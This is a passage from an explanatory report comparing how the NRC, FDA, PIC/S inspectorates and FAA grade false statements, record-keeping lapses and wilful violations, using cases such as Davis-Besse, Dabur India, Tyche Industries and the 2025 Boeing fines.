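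In the criminal case that followed, FirstEnergy agreed in January 2006 to pay $28 million under a deal to defer prosecution, according to Good Jobs First, which runs a database of corporate penalties. The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC while trying to keep the plant running beyond 31 December 2001.

### Would the NRC have ordered a shutdown?

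The level I grades depend on the NRC's own account of what it would have done. The agency had an interest in that account because critics were asking why it had let the plant keep running. Its officials had also disagreed in 2001, when they actually had to make the decision.

Meserve's reply reproduces the inspector general's findings. All the relevant staff had agreed to the draft order, but the director of the NRC's reactor office told the inspector general that he never intended to issue it because he lacked a regulatory basis. The commissioners replied that no senior staff member remembered the director raising these doubts. They said they had "no doubt" that the agency would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not given a sufficient safety reason for waiting.

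Steven Long, an NRC risk analyst who wanted to issue the order, described how staff gave their opinions by a show of hands. Managers opposed the order and technical reviewers supported it, according to his *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (2003). All of them thought the plant was unlikely to eject a nozzle before 16 February, but Long did not accept that this ruled out a significant safety concern.

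The NRC's record gives another reason for doubt. GAO found that in 28 years the agency had issued only one enforcement order to shut down an operating power plant, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's resident inspectors had information about boric acid on the lid and clogged air monitors, but the agency did not act on it. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, the inspector general (Bell, 2004) says an inspector reported adverse conditions to a regional manager, but the information did not reach other managers who could have evaluated it.

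There are good replies to these doubts, at least for the false answers in 2001. The NRC's disagreement arose partly because nobody had established that the plant was leaking. The plant's operating rules banned any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, so a known leak would have left officials much less discretion. FirstEnergy's safety case for waiting also relied partly on its inaccurate answers. The commissioners maintained that a shutdown order was the default unless the company could justify a delay. If so, honest answers would have made an order more likely. The NRC may also get plants to shut down more often than its rare orders suggest, because an operator can agree to stop before the agency issues one, as FirstEnergy did.

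However, the NRC's 2005 statement described what the agency would have done if it had known about the leak, while the grid depends on what it would have done with complete and accurate answers. Honest answers would have disclosed thick deposits, signs of corrosion and nozzles that nobody could inspect, but not a confirmed leak, because FirstEnergy had not traced the source. Long believed that the NRC could order an inspection without proof of a leak, since all six similar plants had already turned out to have leaks. The NRC had already drafted an order and the reviewers supported it, so honest answers would probably have been enough for the agency to issue it.

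The case for level I is weaker for the false cleaning records from April 2000. Cracks around the circumference of these nozzles, which could cause a nozzle to break off, were not discovered until 2001. NRC inspectors had also seen signs of the deposits without recognising what they meant. Accurate records might have led only to further questions, which would make the violation level II. The NRC's best answer is that the ban on leaks already applied in 2000, but this assumes accurate records would have led somebody to identify the leak.

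### Hindsight

When the NRC graded these violations, it knew how badly the lid had corroded. That knowledge could easily have made a shutdown order in 2001 seem more certain than it was. In 2003, the commissioners themselves had called criticism of the decision to let the plant run "Monday-morning quarterbacking" because it relied on corrosion that staff had not known about.

These positions are consistent if, when grading a false statement, NRC staff take into account the facts that the company withheld but leave out anything that nobody knew at the time. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy withheld facts about the deposits and the blocked inspections, but nobody knew the full extent of the corrosion. Documents from the time help staff to separate the two kinds of information. In this case, the NRC had its bulletin, its draft order and FirstEnergy's video from 2000. Most cases will not have a draft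 order, so officials will have to rely more on judgement about what the agency would have done.

Hindsight can also make a decision look better than it was. Meserve argued that the inspection had validated the staff's judgement about the nozzles, because the cracks were within the predicted range. Long pointed out that the earlier risk estimates had covered 65 of the plant's 69 nozzles, leaving out the one that developed a crack around its circumference and the two that had cavities beside them. A good outcome could make a false statement seem less important in the same way, so the FAA's instruction to ignore fortuitous facts would be a sensible safeguard here too.

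### False statements that made no difference

If an operator lies about a test, a low severity grade would be a poor result for a regulator that depends on honest reporting, even if the NRC would have done nothing had it known the truth. The operator could not have been sure in advance that the lie would be harmless. Grading the lie by its effect on the NRC's decisions would also reward companies for having a passive regulator, since the less the NRC would have done with the truth, the less serious the lie would be.

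The NRC limits this problem in several ways. The grid covers information that would have led to a substantial inquiry, even if the inquiry would have found nothing wrong. A lie about a missing test can therefore be level II even if the equipment later passes. Wilful violations are also usually graded at least level III, whatever the NRC would have done with the correct information. In serious cases, the agency can suspend or revoke a company's licence if the company's failure to provide or correct information casts doubt on its basic trustworthiness.

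The grade still depends partly on luck, because two equally dishonest operators can receive level I and level III if only one of them concealed something that would have led to a halt. A regulator could avoid this by grading on intent alone, but it would then treat a lie that kept a dangerous reactor running no more severely than one about a trivial form. It could instead ask whether the information could have influenced a reasonable official. That would be easier to establish, because the NRC would not have to reconstruct its own decisions, and it would cover more lies that happened to make no difference. But it would separate the top grades poorly, since much information could influence an official without leading to a shutdown.

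## Ranking by lost assurance: drug manufacturing inspections

Drug regulators take careless internal records more seriously than the NRC, which may not grade them at all if a nuclear plant's equipment works and nobody has misled the agency. This is because drug regulators regard the record of how a factory made a drug as part of the evidence that the drug is safe. US law can class a drug as "adulterated" even if the drug itself has no defect.

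Under section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. 351(a)(2)(B)), as the FDA (2026) summarises it in draft guidance for manufacturers, a drug is adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls for making, processing, packing or holding it do not conform to CGMP. Other provisions of the Act cover drugs that are contaminated or weaker than they should be. A procedural violation in the factory can therefore make a drug illegal, whatever the drug's condition.

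### Why a passing test is not enough

Manufacturers test only a sample of each batch, because many tests destroy the tablet or vial. Suppose a batch contains a million tablets and one in every thousand is contaminated. If the laboratory picks 20 tablets at random, the chance that all 20 are clean is:

0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

The batch would pass 98% of the time, and about 1,000 contaminated tablets would then go on sale. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of them, the laboratory would have to test about 3,000 tablets. Detection can be less likely in practice, because residue from poor cleaning may end up mostly in the first tablets off the line, and a sample from later in the run would miss it.

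Tests also detect only the problems they are designed to detect. A test of a tablet's strength measures the intended active ingredient and may not detect traces of another drug that the factory made earlier on the same machine.

For these reasons, the FDA concentrates on the process. Its *Drug Manufacturing Inspections* (2017), a programme of instructions for inspectors, describes a firm as in a "state of control" if its conditions and practices assure compliance with CGMP. Such a firm provides adequate assurance of its drugs' quality, strength, identity and purity.

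That assurance has several parts. Before selling a drug, the manufacturer validates its process by running it under intensive testing to show that it reliably produces a sound product. Batch records then show that workers followed the validated process each time, and the final test is a check on both. If the firm never validated the process, or if nobody can trust the records, only the final test is left, and testing a sample of 20 tablets is not enough to establish the drug's quality.

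This argument is stronger for tablets than for pumps. When the NRC accepts a later test as evidence that a pump worked all along, the test was done on that same pump. A drug company cannot test the tablets it has already sold, and testing the ones it kept gives only limited evidence about the rest.

### What inspectors examine

Until 2012, the law required the FDA to inspect US drug factories every two years but set no comparable requirement for foreign ones. The agency now selects both for inspection according to risk. Before a routine inspection, staff compile a dossier on the factory's products, past inspections, recalls and complaints.

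The FDA divides a factory's work into six systems, and the 2017 programme gives examples of problems that could show that a system has failed. The agency has since updated the programme, partly to allow alternatives to on-site inspections, according to the trade notice *FDA: New Inspection Guidance*.

| System | What it covers | Example of a failure in the 2017 programme |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Approving procedures, releasing batches, investigating problems | A pattern of failing to investigate discrepancies |
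| Facilities and equipment | Buildings, maintenance, cleaning | Contamination, or a reasonable potential for it by a demonstrated route |
| Materials | Ingredients, containers, water, storage | A pattern of failing to test the identity of ingredients |
| Production | Making the drug and checking it along the way | A pattern of incomplete or missing batch records |
| Packaging and labelling | Labels, packaging, expiry dates | Poor controls that could lead to mislabelling |
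| Laboratory control | Test methods, test data, shelf-life studies | A pattern of failing to keep raw data |

A full inspection covers at least four systems and an abbreviated one at least two, and both must include the quality system. New factories get a full inspection, as do firms that move in and out of compliance. Inspectors look closely at a few products and apply their conclusions to everything that passes through the same system. A firm should handle incoming ingredients the same way for all its drugs, so if it handles them badly for one, the others are in doubt too.

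A system is out of control if it cannot give adequate assurance of its products' quality, and one such system puts the whole firm out of control. An excellent production line cannot make up for an unreliable laboratory, because nobody could rely on the laboratory's results for the line's products.

The 2017 programme treats only some lapses as signs that a system has failed. Of its 37 examples, 25 involve a "pattern", so a single missing investigation report would not fit them. Most of the others concern contamination or the lack of basic proof, such as validation of a process or test method. Without validation, a firm has no evidence that following its procedures would produce a good drug, so inspectors do not need to find repeated lapses.

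The FDA's newer programme for factories that make active ingredients, *Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Process Inspection* (August 2025), also refers to patterns, but says that one significant deficiency may indicate that a system has failed. Its examples include data integrity failures, which can occur in any of the six systems. Staff might backdate or invent test results, alter raw data, or "test into compliance" by repeating a test until it gives a passing result. The FDA expects each record to show who made it and to be legible, accurate, written at the time of the work, and either original or a true copy.

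FDA staff do not need a defective sample to act under either programme. The 2017 version adds that they can act even when samples meet their specifications.

### Form 483 and the company's reply

When the inspection ends, the inspectors give the company's managers a Form 483 listing the problems they observed. They do not formally grade each observation, but they list the more important ones first within each system. They combine similar observations into one, and if they call something "inadequate", they must explain why and how.

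The form lists only significant observations. The FDA says in its frequently asked questions that inspectors leave out conditions whose significance is unknown or questionable, so the list may be incomplete. The company must also correct related problems that the form does not mention.

A company does not have to reply, but a reply can be a key part of the FDA's decision on what to do next. According to the FDA's draft guidance, the agency plans to review a reply in detail if it arrives within 15 business days, and would not ordinarily delay a warning letter to consider a later one. The company should assess the risk to patients from its current stock and from unexpired drugs it has already sold. It should also say whether each problem is isolated or systemic, because many of the FDA's examples of system failure depend on a pattern. An executive with authority over the necessary resources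 should sign the reply. Promising to correct the problems does not prevent the FDA from taking action.

### How the FDA grades the factory

The FDA then assigns the whole factory one of its three grades: no action, voluntary action or official action indicated. Under the 2017 programme, if inspectors document that any system is out of control, the initial grade is official action indicated. The field office has 45 days after the inspection to send its analysis to the FDA's Office of Manufacturing Quality, which has another 45 days to settle the grade.

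The final grade depends partly on what the FDA decides to do about the factory. Under its *Establishment Inspection Report Conclusions and Decisions* (2022), the FDA must give an inspection a final grade of "official action indicated" if it leads to a warning letter, and "voluntary action indicated" if it leads to an untitled letter, which is a milder notice. The agency also uses the voluntary grade when inspectors found objectionable conditions but the field office is not prepared to recommend formal action.

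The FDA assigns its initial grade before it responds, as the NRC does with its grades, but the FDA's final grade also reflects its response. The final grade is therefore a weaker measure of how bad the conditions were. Two factories with similar problems could receive different final grades because the agency sent a warning letter to only one of them.

The milder grades have few direct consequences. After a "no action" result, inspectors may still raise small points for discussion, which the FDA (2024) warns could become formal observations if the company does not correct them. After a "voluntary action" result, the company may receive an untitled letter.

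Official action can stop a company from selling its drugs in the United States. The FDA usually starts by sending a warning letter that describes the violations, and the company must respond in writing within 15 working days. The FDA can also withhold approval of new drugs whose applications name the factory. For foreign factories, it can issue an import alert, which lets it detain or refuse shipments because of how the factory appears to have made the drugs, even if it has found no fault in the shipment itself. The FDA may also go to court or ask the company to recall drugs.

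### A false logbook at Dabur India

A recent case shows how much weight the FDA gives to records when it has not identified a defective product. In January 2026, the agency inspected a factory in western India where Dabur India makes non-prescription drugs. The inspector asked for the logbook of a production line that managers said was reserved for one kind of product. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Dabur India Limited MARCS-CMS 728828* (2026), Dabur took several days to produce a logbook, which looked newly made. The inspector later found the original in the document room. The new version omitted several drugs for the US market that Dabur had made on the same line.

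The omission mattered because residue from one drug can contaminate the next on shared equipment. Dabur checked its cleaning of one shared line only by visual inspection, and it had not validated its cleaning of another. A logbook showing only one kind of product would have hidden the need for such checks.

The inspector also compared the laboratory's original data with the values Dabur reported for several batches and found that figures for acidity, viscosity, melting range and another quality measure did not match. No discrepancy involved a result outside the drug's specification, but the FDA still cited the company's quality unit for approving the records. For some batches, Dabur could not produce the test procedures or data behind the results on its certificates. Its laboratory notebooks recorded that microbiology plates were in the incubators when they were not.

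Dabur blamed the false logbook on weak document controls, and the mismatched values on transcription practices and an under-resourced quality unit. It promised to retrain staff, revise procedures and test some samples. The FDA objected that the company was treating the problems as "isolated procedural gaps" when they showed a breakdown in its quality oversight. It called the number of samples that Dabur proposed to test for cross-contamination "statistically insufficient". It also criticised Dabur for failing to offer complete testing of all potentially affected drugs that had not expired, which suggests that testing could still help.

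The process took about six months. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA Form 483 flags falsified records and live bird infestation* (2026) reported that inspectors gave Dabur a Form 483 with nine observations in January and that the form became public on 26 May. On 13 May, the FDA had recommended that the company consider withdrawing certain drugs from the US market. Dabur recalled some of them on 2 June, and the FDA placed the factory's drugs on import alert three days later. The company had already lost much of its access to the US market when the warning letter followed on 24 July.

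### Critical, major and other deficiencies

Many other regulators grade each problem separately. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of drug inspectorates, recommends three grades: critical, major and other. All EU member states use these categories, according to the trade article *A global Approach to Classification of GMP Deficiencies?*. The FDA belongs to PIC/S but does not grade its observations this way.

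PIC/S's *Guidance on Classification of GMP Deficiencies* (2019) defines the grades as follows. GMP is the international name for what the US calls CGMP.

| Grade | Definition |
|---|---|
| Critical | Has produced a harmful product or creates a significant risk of doing so; or involves fraud, misrepresentation or falsification of products or data |
| Major | Not critical, but may produce a drug that does not match its authorisation or specification, leaves a required control ineffective, breaches the factory's licence in a major way, or shows a failure in releasing batches |
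| Other | Departs from GMP but is neither critical nor major, or there is too little information to grade it higher |

Below these, a one-off minor discrepancy usually gets only a comment.

Lost assurance alone generally makes a deficiency major, because the definition of critical requires either a risk of harm or dishonesty. But inspectors need less evidence of harm to grade a deficiency as critical when the potential failure is more dangerous. PIC/S lists a lack of validation for equipment cleaning as major, but for sterilisation of a sterile product as critical. An injection that is not sterile can kill a patient, so unproven sterilisation is itself a significant risk.

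The PIC/S decision procedure, which the guidance also presents as a flow chart, has four steps:

1. The inspector considers the risk of harm and asks whether the deficiency is clearly critical.
2. If it is not, the inspector evaluates it in detail and gives it an initial grade.
3. The inspector considers anything that makes the risk higher or lower.
4. The inspector keeps the initial grade or moves it up or down by one level, if the deficiency fits the intent of the new grade's definition.

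The risk is higher if the product is easily contaminated, if managers failed to protect patients from a known problem, or if the firm did not properly fix the same deficiency after an earlier inspection. It is lower if a second safeguard would catch the error. For example, a factory might store printed packaging in such disorder that workers could mix up two drugs. If a validated camera system checks every finished pack, the inspector can lower the grade.

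Regulators then choose the sanction separately. PIC/S suggests that they consider the company's history, its cooperation and whether it acted with indifference or premeditation. Sanctions range from a warning to a recall, loss of a licence or prosecution. Australia's drug regulator, the TGA, uses definitions from PIC/S and says in *GMP deficiencies* that it will consider regulatory action if it finds a critical deficiency.

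### How small lapses add up

PIC/S allows inspectors to combine several "other" deficiencies into a major one, and several lesser deficiencies into a critical one. The deficiencies must be related, and each must support the central problem that the inspector describes.

Suppose an inspector finds a cleaning label with no date, an old version of the cleaning procedure on a wall and a new worker with no record of cleaning training. Each by itself might count as an "other" deficiency. Together, they suggest that the factory does not control its cleaning, which fits the definition of a major deficiency because a required control is not working effectively. If the first two findings had instead concerned fire doors and a late complaint report, the three would not suggest a common problem.

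The FDA reaches a similar result by looking for patterns, although its grade applies to the whole factory. Both approaches treat repeated lapses as evidence about the system behind them. One missing signature could be an accident, but 20 in a month strongly suggest that nobody checks the records. This differs from adding up the danger from each lapse, because 20 harmless lapses can still show that the next one is likely to go unnoticed.

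A drug inspector can therefore combine lapses that left no physical trace, which the NRC's colour system does not allow.

PIC/S acknowledges that the way inspectors write and group deficiencies can affect their classification, which is the weakness of this approach. An inspector who lists three small cleaning problems separately may report three "other" deficiencies, while a colleague who sees the connection may report one major deficiency. Inspectors must explain the connection when they group deficiencies, which limits arbitrary grouping but does little about an inspector who misses a pattern.

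### A backdated cleaning record

Suppose workers must clean a mixer before using it for a different drug and sign the cleaning record immediately afterward. One worker cleans the mixer but forgets to sign. A supervisor notices the missing signature three days later, and the worker signs with the original date. The next batch from the mixer passes every final test.

Under PIC/S, the grade depends mainly on whether the inspector regards this as falsification. The cleaning took place, but the record falsely implies that the worker signed it on the day. If that is falsification, the deficiency is critical by definition, whatever the batch's test results. If the worker had left the single signature missing, it would probably have been graded as a comment or an "other" deficiency. A late entry with the true date and an explanation should be graded no worse than that.

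PIC/S lists having no cleaning records at all as only a major deficiency, so an inspector could grade one backdated record more severely. That looks odd if the grade is meant to measure how much is known about the mixer. The best defence is that an inspector who finds no records knows what is missing, whereas a false record can mislead the inspector and cast doubt on all the other records that appear to be in order.

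The defence is weaker if the factory can prove, perhaps from an automatic log, that the worker cleaned the mixer and that nobody backdated anything else. PIC/S lets inspectors lower a critical deficiency by one level when other safeguards reduce the risk. But it defines falsification as critical without mentioning risk, and defines a major deficiency as one that is not critical, so it is unclear whether an inspector could lower the grade here.

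Under US law, the batch is adulterated if the backdating means the firm did not follow CGMP when making it. That would not decide the factory's grade, because FDA inspectors would also need to establish whether the record was an isolated lapse, for example by comparing other cleaning records with staff rotas and equipment logs. If they found nothing else, the factory would probably receive the voluntary grade, because one backdated record would not show that the quality system was out of control. Official action would be much more likely if workers regularly backdated records or managers told them to.

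In August 2024, the FDA inspected a factory in India where Tyche Industries makes active drug ingredients. According to the FDA's *Tyche Industries Ltd MARCS-CMS 693081* (2025), three managers admitted helping to prepare a "backdated calculation sheet" for the inspector. A Tyche manager also reported that two operators had admitted inventing drying temperatures for a batch when the oven was not switched on. The batch later failed its test for leftover solvents. Inspectors also found bare footprints inside equipment labeled as clean.

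The FDA put Tyche on import alert in January 2025 and sent a warning letter in February. The invented oven temperatures concealed a fault in how the factory made the drug, which illustrates why a false record makes inspectors look further. The factory had so many other problems that the case does not show how the agency would have graded the backdated sheet alone.

The FDA also treats backdating as a warning sign when it inspects factories before approving a drug. The FDA (2026) issued a new programme for these inspections in June. GMP Insiders' *FDA Rewrites Its Preapproval Inspection Playbook* reports that the programme lists backdated results from shelf-life studies as an indicator of unreliable data. If inspectors find a pattern of such problems, the team leader should consider extending the inspection to drugs the factory already sells.

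The batch's passing result in the example would do little to resolve the case under either scheme. The final tests may not have checked for the drug previously in the mixer. The firm could test retained samples for traces of that drug, and a clean result would help it decide whether to recall the batch. But that result would not show whether the firm's other cleaning records were true.

### Whether every paper lapse is serious

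Read literally, the adulteration rule sets no minimum severity. It could apply to a batch with one missing signature as well as to a batch that nobody sterilised. Any large factory probably has some lapse in its records, so the FDA could find adulterated drugs almost anywhere it looked. A label this broad also gives the public little idea of how dangerous a drug is.

Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner whose own clinical trials the agency had inspected, writes in *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483* that companies always worry that a minor error could set off a series of events that damages their finances and reputation. He thinks people too often use the form as a measure of a firm's overall quality, when its purpose is to draw attention to problems that need correcting. This concern has some merit because the form is public, while the FDA may take months to decide how serious the problems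 are.

Regulators reply that they use discretion. FDA inspectors leave insignificant matters off the form, and the agency usually looks for a pattern or a significant deficiency before it concludes that a system has failed. According to the FDA's 2024 overview of its inspections, the agency may also decide against official action because of the nature of the observations and the company's commitment to correct the problems. PIC/S inspectors can simply comment on a minor discrepancy.

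Regulators also consider the risk to patients. The FDA's 2017 programme notes that some lapses may matter less for products such as calamine lotion, which have no major effect on the body as a whole and no dosage limits. Under the FDA's 2025 programme, staff who recommend action over an active ingredient should show how the deficiencies have affected or could affect its quality. They should also consider how potent the ingredient is and what the finished drug is for. Even when a deficiency is serious, a regulator may choose its response carefully to avoid a shortage, and PIC/S encourages inspectorates to coordinate to prevent shortages.

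This is a good answer to the worry that trivial lapses will routinely shut factories. It is less satisfactory legally, because under the Act's definition of adulteration a company cannot defend itself by showing that a lapse was harmless, so it has to rely on the FDA's restraint.

When regulators use their discretion to consider patients, the grade measures what could happen if the drug were bad as well as how much assurance was lost. A missing cleaning record matters more for a machine that has just processed a powerful cancer drug than for one that has processed calamine lotion. This still differs from the NRC's grading by harm, because the regulator does not have to show that the cleaning was inadequate.

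Falsification is the main exception, because PIC/S classes it as critical whatever the drug. Inspectors rely largely on a factory's records to judge how much assurance has been lost, and once they find a false one, they have less reason to trust the records that would show the damage was small. The rule can still be harsh on a worker who backdated one signature.

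## Ranking by fault: aviation penalties and wilful violations

The FAA considers fault twice, when it decides whether to punish anyone and when it sets the penalty. A mechanic who signs for an aircraft inspection that never took place can expect the FAA to revoke their certificate, even if the part was sound, while one who forgot the inspection may need only retraining. The danger to passengers could be the same in both cases, so the difference comes from fault.

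### Three kinds of response

The mildest response is compliance action, which aims to correct the cause of a lapse through training, counselling or better procedures, without punishment. Aviation Week's *Checklist* dates this approach to 2015 and reports that the FAA considers it a major cultural change. According to a National Law Review article, the agency's formal guidance on penalties occasionally conflicted with this approach until the current enforcement order combined the two.

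The FAA uses compliance action for people who are willing and able to follow the rules. Its staff look for someone who accepts responsibility, shares information openly, promptly agrees to any correction, and has the resources and skill to make it. If compliance action would not solve the problem, staff can take administrative action by sending a warning notice or a letter recording what the violator has agreed to correct and by when.

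The most serious response is legal enforcement action, such as a fine, suspension or revocation. Staff must refer a case to the FAA's lawyers if the conduct was intentional or reckless, if the violator failed to complete an agreed correction, or if a law requires legal action. They must also refer conduct, including honest mistakes, that created an unacceptable risk which milder measures could not address. A deliberate violation normally goes to the lawyers however small the danger. To make an exception, staff must explain in writing why legal action would serve no useful purpose.

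The FAA sometimes rules out milder responses for a whole class of offences, as it did in January 2021 for passengers who assault, threaten or interfere with the crew.

### How severity and fault set the penalty

The FAA's lawyers begin with the severity level for that type of violation, from 1 to 3. They then place the violator in one of three categories of culpability:

- **Careless:** the violator fell below the standard expected of a reasonable person in the same circumstances.
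- **Reckless:** the violator showed gross disregard for safety or a safety standard, or deliberate indifference to it.
- **Intentional:** the violator acted deliberately and knew that the conduct was prohibited.

The FAA regards its rules as the minimum acceptable standard of conduct, so it treats anyone who breaks one as at least careless and has no category for a blameless violation. The severity level and culpability together determine a general range for the penalty.

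| Severity | Careless | Reckless or intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Low | Moderate |
| Level 2 | Moderate | High |
| Level 3 | High | Maximum |

Recklessness or intent raises the penalty by one range, as much as one extra severity level would. In the NRC's grid for false information, greater fault can similarly offset milder consequences. The FAA puts recklessness and intent in the same column, so its lawyers can reach the higher range without proving that the violator knew the rule.

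The general range then translates into a specific one, which depends on who committed the violation. These are the figures in the FAA's November 2022 revision of the order:

| Range | Individual pilot or mechanic | Smallest businesses, most violations | Large business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20–60 days' suspension | $1,000–$2,500 | $3,000–$9,500 |
| Moderate | 60–120 days | $2,500–$5,500 | $9,500–$20,500 |
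| High | 90–150 days | $5,500–$8,000 | $20,500–$28,500 |
| Maximum | 150–270 days | $8,000–$14,950 | $28,500–$37,377 |

The lawyers start in the middle of the range and adjust for the circumstances. A systemic problem increases the penalty, and so does experience, because the FAA holds a pilot with 2,000 flying hours to a higher standard than one with 200. The degree of danger can raise or lower the penalty. The lawyers judge danger by the consequences the violator could reasonably have foreseen, although actual harm can be evidence of what was foreseeable.

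The top figures in the table are out of date, and the legal maximum on the day of the violation overrides them. A 2024 law raised the maximum for large companies from $41,577 to $75,000 per violation, according to the Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024). For small businesses, the maximum for most violations is now $17,062. These limits did not rise in 2026 because the White House Office of Management and Budget cancelled that year's inflation adjustment. A lapse in government funding had left it without the necessary price data, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

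The higher limit raises the penalties that large companies face for fault. Under the 2022 figures, the midpoint for a level 3 violation was $24,500 if the company was careless and about $33,000 if it was reckless. If the FAA keeps the other boundaries where they were, the reckless midpoint would rise to about $52,000.

### Records and reports

Paperwork breaches appear at all three severity levels. The examples below come from the FAA's table of violations.

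| Level | Record-keeping and reporting breaches |
|---|---|
| 1 | An improper or incomplete entry in a maintenance record; an unsigned maintenance release; a late report before a space launch |
| 2 | No entry at all in a maintenance record; an airline's inaccurate report on mechanical reliability; a repair station's late report of a defect; no report before a space launch |
| 3 | Withholding a record that the FAA is entitled to see; refusing an inspection; a repair station's failure to report a defect at all; failing to preserve the records of a space mishap |

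The level generally rises with how much information the FAA or the aircraft's next user loses. An incomplete entry still gives the next mechanic something to check, but a missing one may leave no sign that anyone did the work. An airport that keeps no record of its own safety inspections commits a level 2 violation, while one that has the record and withholds it commits a level 3 violation.

Some late reports are more serious. An airline that is late sending required information to the national database of pilot records commits a level 3 violation. Other airlines use the database when deciding whether to hire a pilot, so a record that arrives after the decision may be of little use.

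The level for skipped or badly performed maintenance depends on the foreseeable danger. The lapse is level 1 if it could not realistically have caused death, serious injury or severe damage. It is level 2 if such an outcome was realistic but would not happen often, and level 3 if it was more likely. Ignoring an airworthiness directive, the FAA's mandatory instruction to correct a known unsafe condition, is normally level 3.

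Because the levels are fixed, the lawyers don't have to work out what the agency would have done with the right information, as the NRC often does. The levels are also less sensitive to the facts of each case. An airline's inaccurate reliability report starts at level 2 whether it conceals a broken reading light or a pattern of engine failures, although the lawyers can choose another level in unusual circumstances.

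### One missed inspection, three mechanics

Suppose three mechanics at different airlines each miss the same inspection. Missing it could realistically cause a serious accident but would not often cause one, so each violation is level 2. All three mechanics have clean records.

The first mechanic forgot. If they admit it and agree to retraining, the FAA can settle the matter through compliance action. If the case reaches the lawyers, the range for a careless level 2 violation is a suspension of 60 to 120 days. The lawyers would start at 90 days and could reduce the suspension because the lapse was "inadvertent", the FAA's term for inattention without a purposeful choice. The mechanic would have to prove this, as violators must for any mitigating factor.

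The second mechanic knew that the inspection was due and did not care. This is at least reckless, so FAA staff would have to refer the case. The suspension range in this case is 90 to 150 days, with a starting point of 120. It overlaps with the range for carelessness, so the second mechanic might get a suspension only a little longer than the first mechanic's. The larger difference is that the first mechanic might never face a suspension.

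The third mechanic skipped the inspection and signed the record to show it as done. The usual sanction is revocation, generally of every certificate the mechanic holds. If the mechanic is also a pilot, they would normally lose both certificates and have to apply for new ones.

The categories work less well for a mechanic who knowingly breaks the rule by postponing the inspection one day to help a colleague with an urgent repair. The violation is intentional, so it falls in the same range as the second mechanic's, although most people would blame this mechanic less. The lawyers could consider that the short delay makes the lapse less hazardous, but they would still start at 120 days.

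### Why falsification costs a certificate

A mechanic who carelessly leaves a maintenance entry incomplete commits a level 1 violation, which carries a suspension of 20 to 60 days. A deliberately false entry in the same logbook generally leads to revocation. Intent affects the penalty more here than anywhere in the sanction matrix, where it raises the penalty by only one range.

The FAA justifies this by treating revocation as a judgement about whether somebody is qualified. Besides technical skill, a certificate holder needs care, judgement and responsibility, and the agency considers some single acts serious enough to show that these are missing. Its list of such acts includes fraudulent statements, cheating on a required test and knowingly concealing an important fact. It also includes flying under the influence of alcohol, so a first offence can lead to revocation even if it involves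 no dishonesty.

The rule is also practical, because a pilot cannot take an engine apart before each flight and has to rely on the mechanic's signature. As in a drug factory, one false entry casts doubt on the rest, including those for jobs the mechanic did properly.

If a pilot gives an incorrect answer on a medical application without intending to deceive, the FAA generally revokes only the medical certificate, but an intentionally false answer is grounds for revoking the pilot's other certificates as well.

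One lie, however, is limited evidence of a person's character. A junior mechanic who signs a false record because a manager insists may be no danger under a better manager. FAA lawyers can seek a lesser sanction in such cases, but they have to coordinate the decision with a senior lawyer and record the reason. Revocation is still the presumed sanction. This is reasonable for a job that depends on unsupervised signatures, but it makes an accurate finding of intent very important.

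### When the violator is a company

A company is liable for violations by its employees and contractors, but its degree of fault can differ from theirs. If a mechanic secretly falsifies a record, the airline may only have been careless. The FAA's lawyers consider which managers took part, what they knew and whether anybody had warned them.

The difference can be worth millions of dollars, because each flight or day in violation can count separately. Suppose a large airline repairs an aircraft badly and flies it 200 times before discovering the fault, and that the repair and each flight are level 2 violations. At the midpoint of $15,000 per careless violation, the total would be:

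201 × $15,000 = $3,015,000

The FAA can limit the total when many careless violations follow from one initial mistake. For a large business at level 2, the range for all the resulting flights together is $300,000 to $500,000. Taking the midpoint and adding $15,000 for the repair gives $415,000. The limit does not apply to reckless or intentional violations. If managers had recklessly ignored warnings about the repair, the total would be:

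201 × $24,500 = $4,924,500

Recklessness therefore makes the penalty almost 12 times as large for the same aircraft and number of flights. The lawyers could still reduce a total they considered disproportionate.

### The 2025 Boeing fines

In September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged three main kinds of breach:

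- There were hundreds of quality-system violations at Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and at the Wichita, Kansas, factory of its subcontractor Spirit AeroSystems.
- Boeing sought airworthiness certificates for two aircraft that were not airworthy, and it departed from its own quality system.
- A Boeing employee pressured a colleague to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the colleague had decided that the aircraft did not meet the applicable standards.

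The colleague belonged to a unit of Boeing employees whom the FAA authorises to perform some functions on its behalf. Pressuring a member of this unit damages the FAA's oversight from inside the company, and the FAA's table of violations puts such interference at level 3.

The fines also covered actions related to an accident on 5 January 2024, when a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The new aircraft was missing four key bolts, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025). Most of the alleged breaches were procedural, but some were substantive, because two of the aircraft were unairworthy.

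The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority but did not publish a breakdown of the total. The legal maximum for an ordinary violation by a large company was then no more than $41,577, so the proposed fines equal about 75 such violations at the maximum, fewer than the hundreds the FAA found. The FAA does not ordinarily add up penalties when a single act breaks several rules, which may explain some of the gap.

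The penalty could have depended heavily on whether Boeing knew the two aircraft were unairworthy. A manufacturer that knowingly presents a nonconforming aircraft for its first airworthiness certificate faces a separate maximum, which was $1,181,581 before the 2025 adjustment. Doing so unknowingly is a level 3 violation under the ordinary limit, which is about one twenty-eighth as much. The FAA did not say in its announcement whether it believed Boeing had known.

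The agency had made similar allegations before. The FAA (2020) proposed $1.25 million in fines over the same system of delegated oversight, alleging that managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant had unduly pressured or interfered with people working on the agency's behalf. Of that, $1,066,655 concerned the structure of the programme. The FAA (2019) had also proposed a fine of more than $3.9 million after Boeing installed weakened wing components on about 133 aircraft. That case involved a physical defect, which the FAA traced to a procedural failure, inadequate oversight of suppliers.

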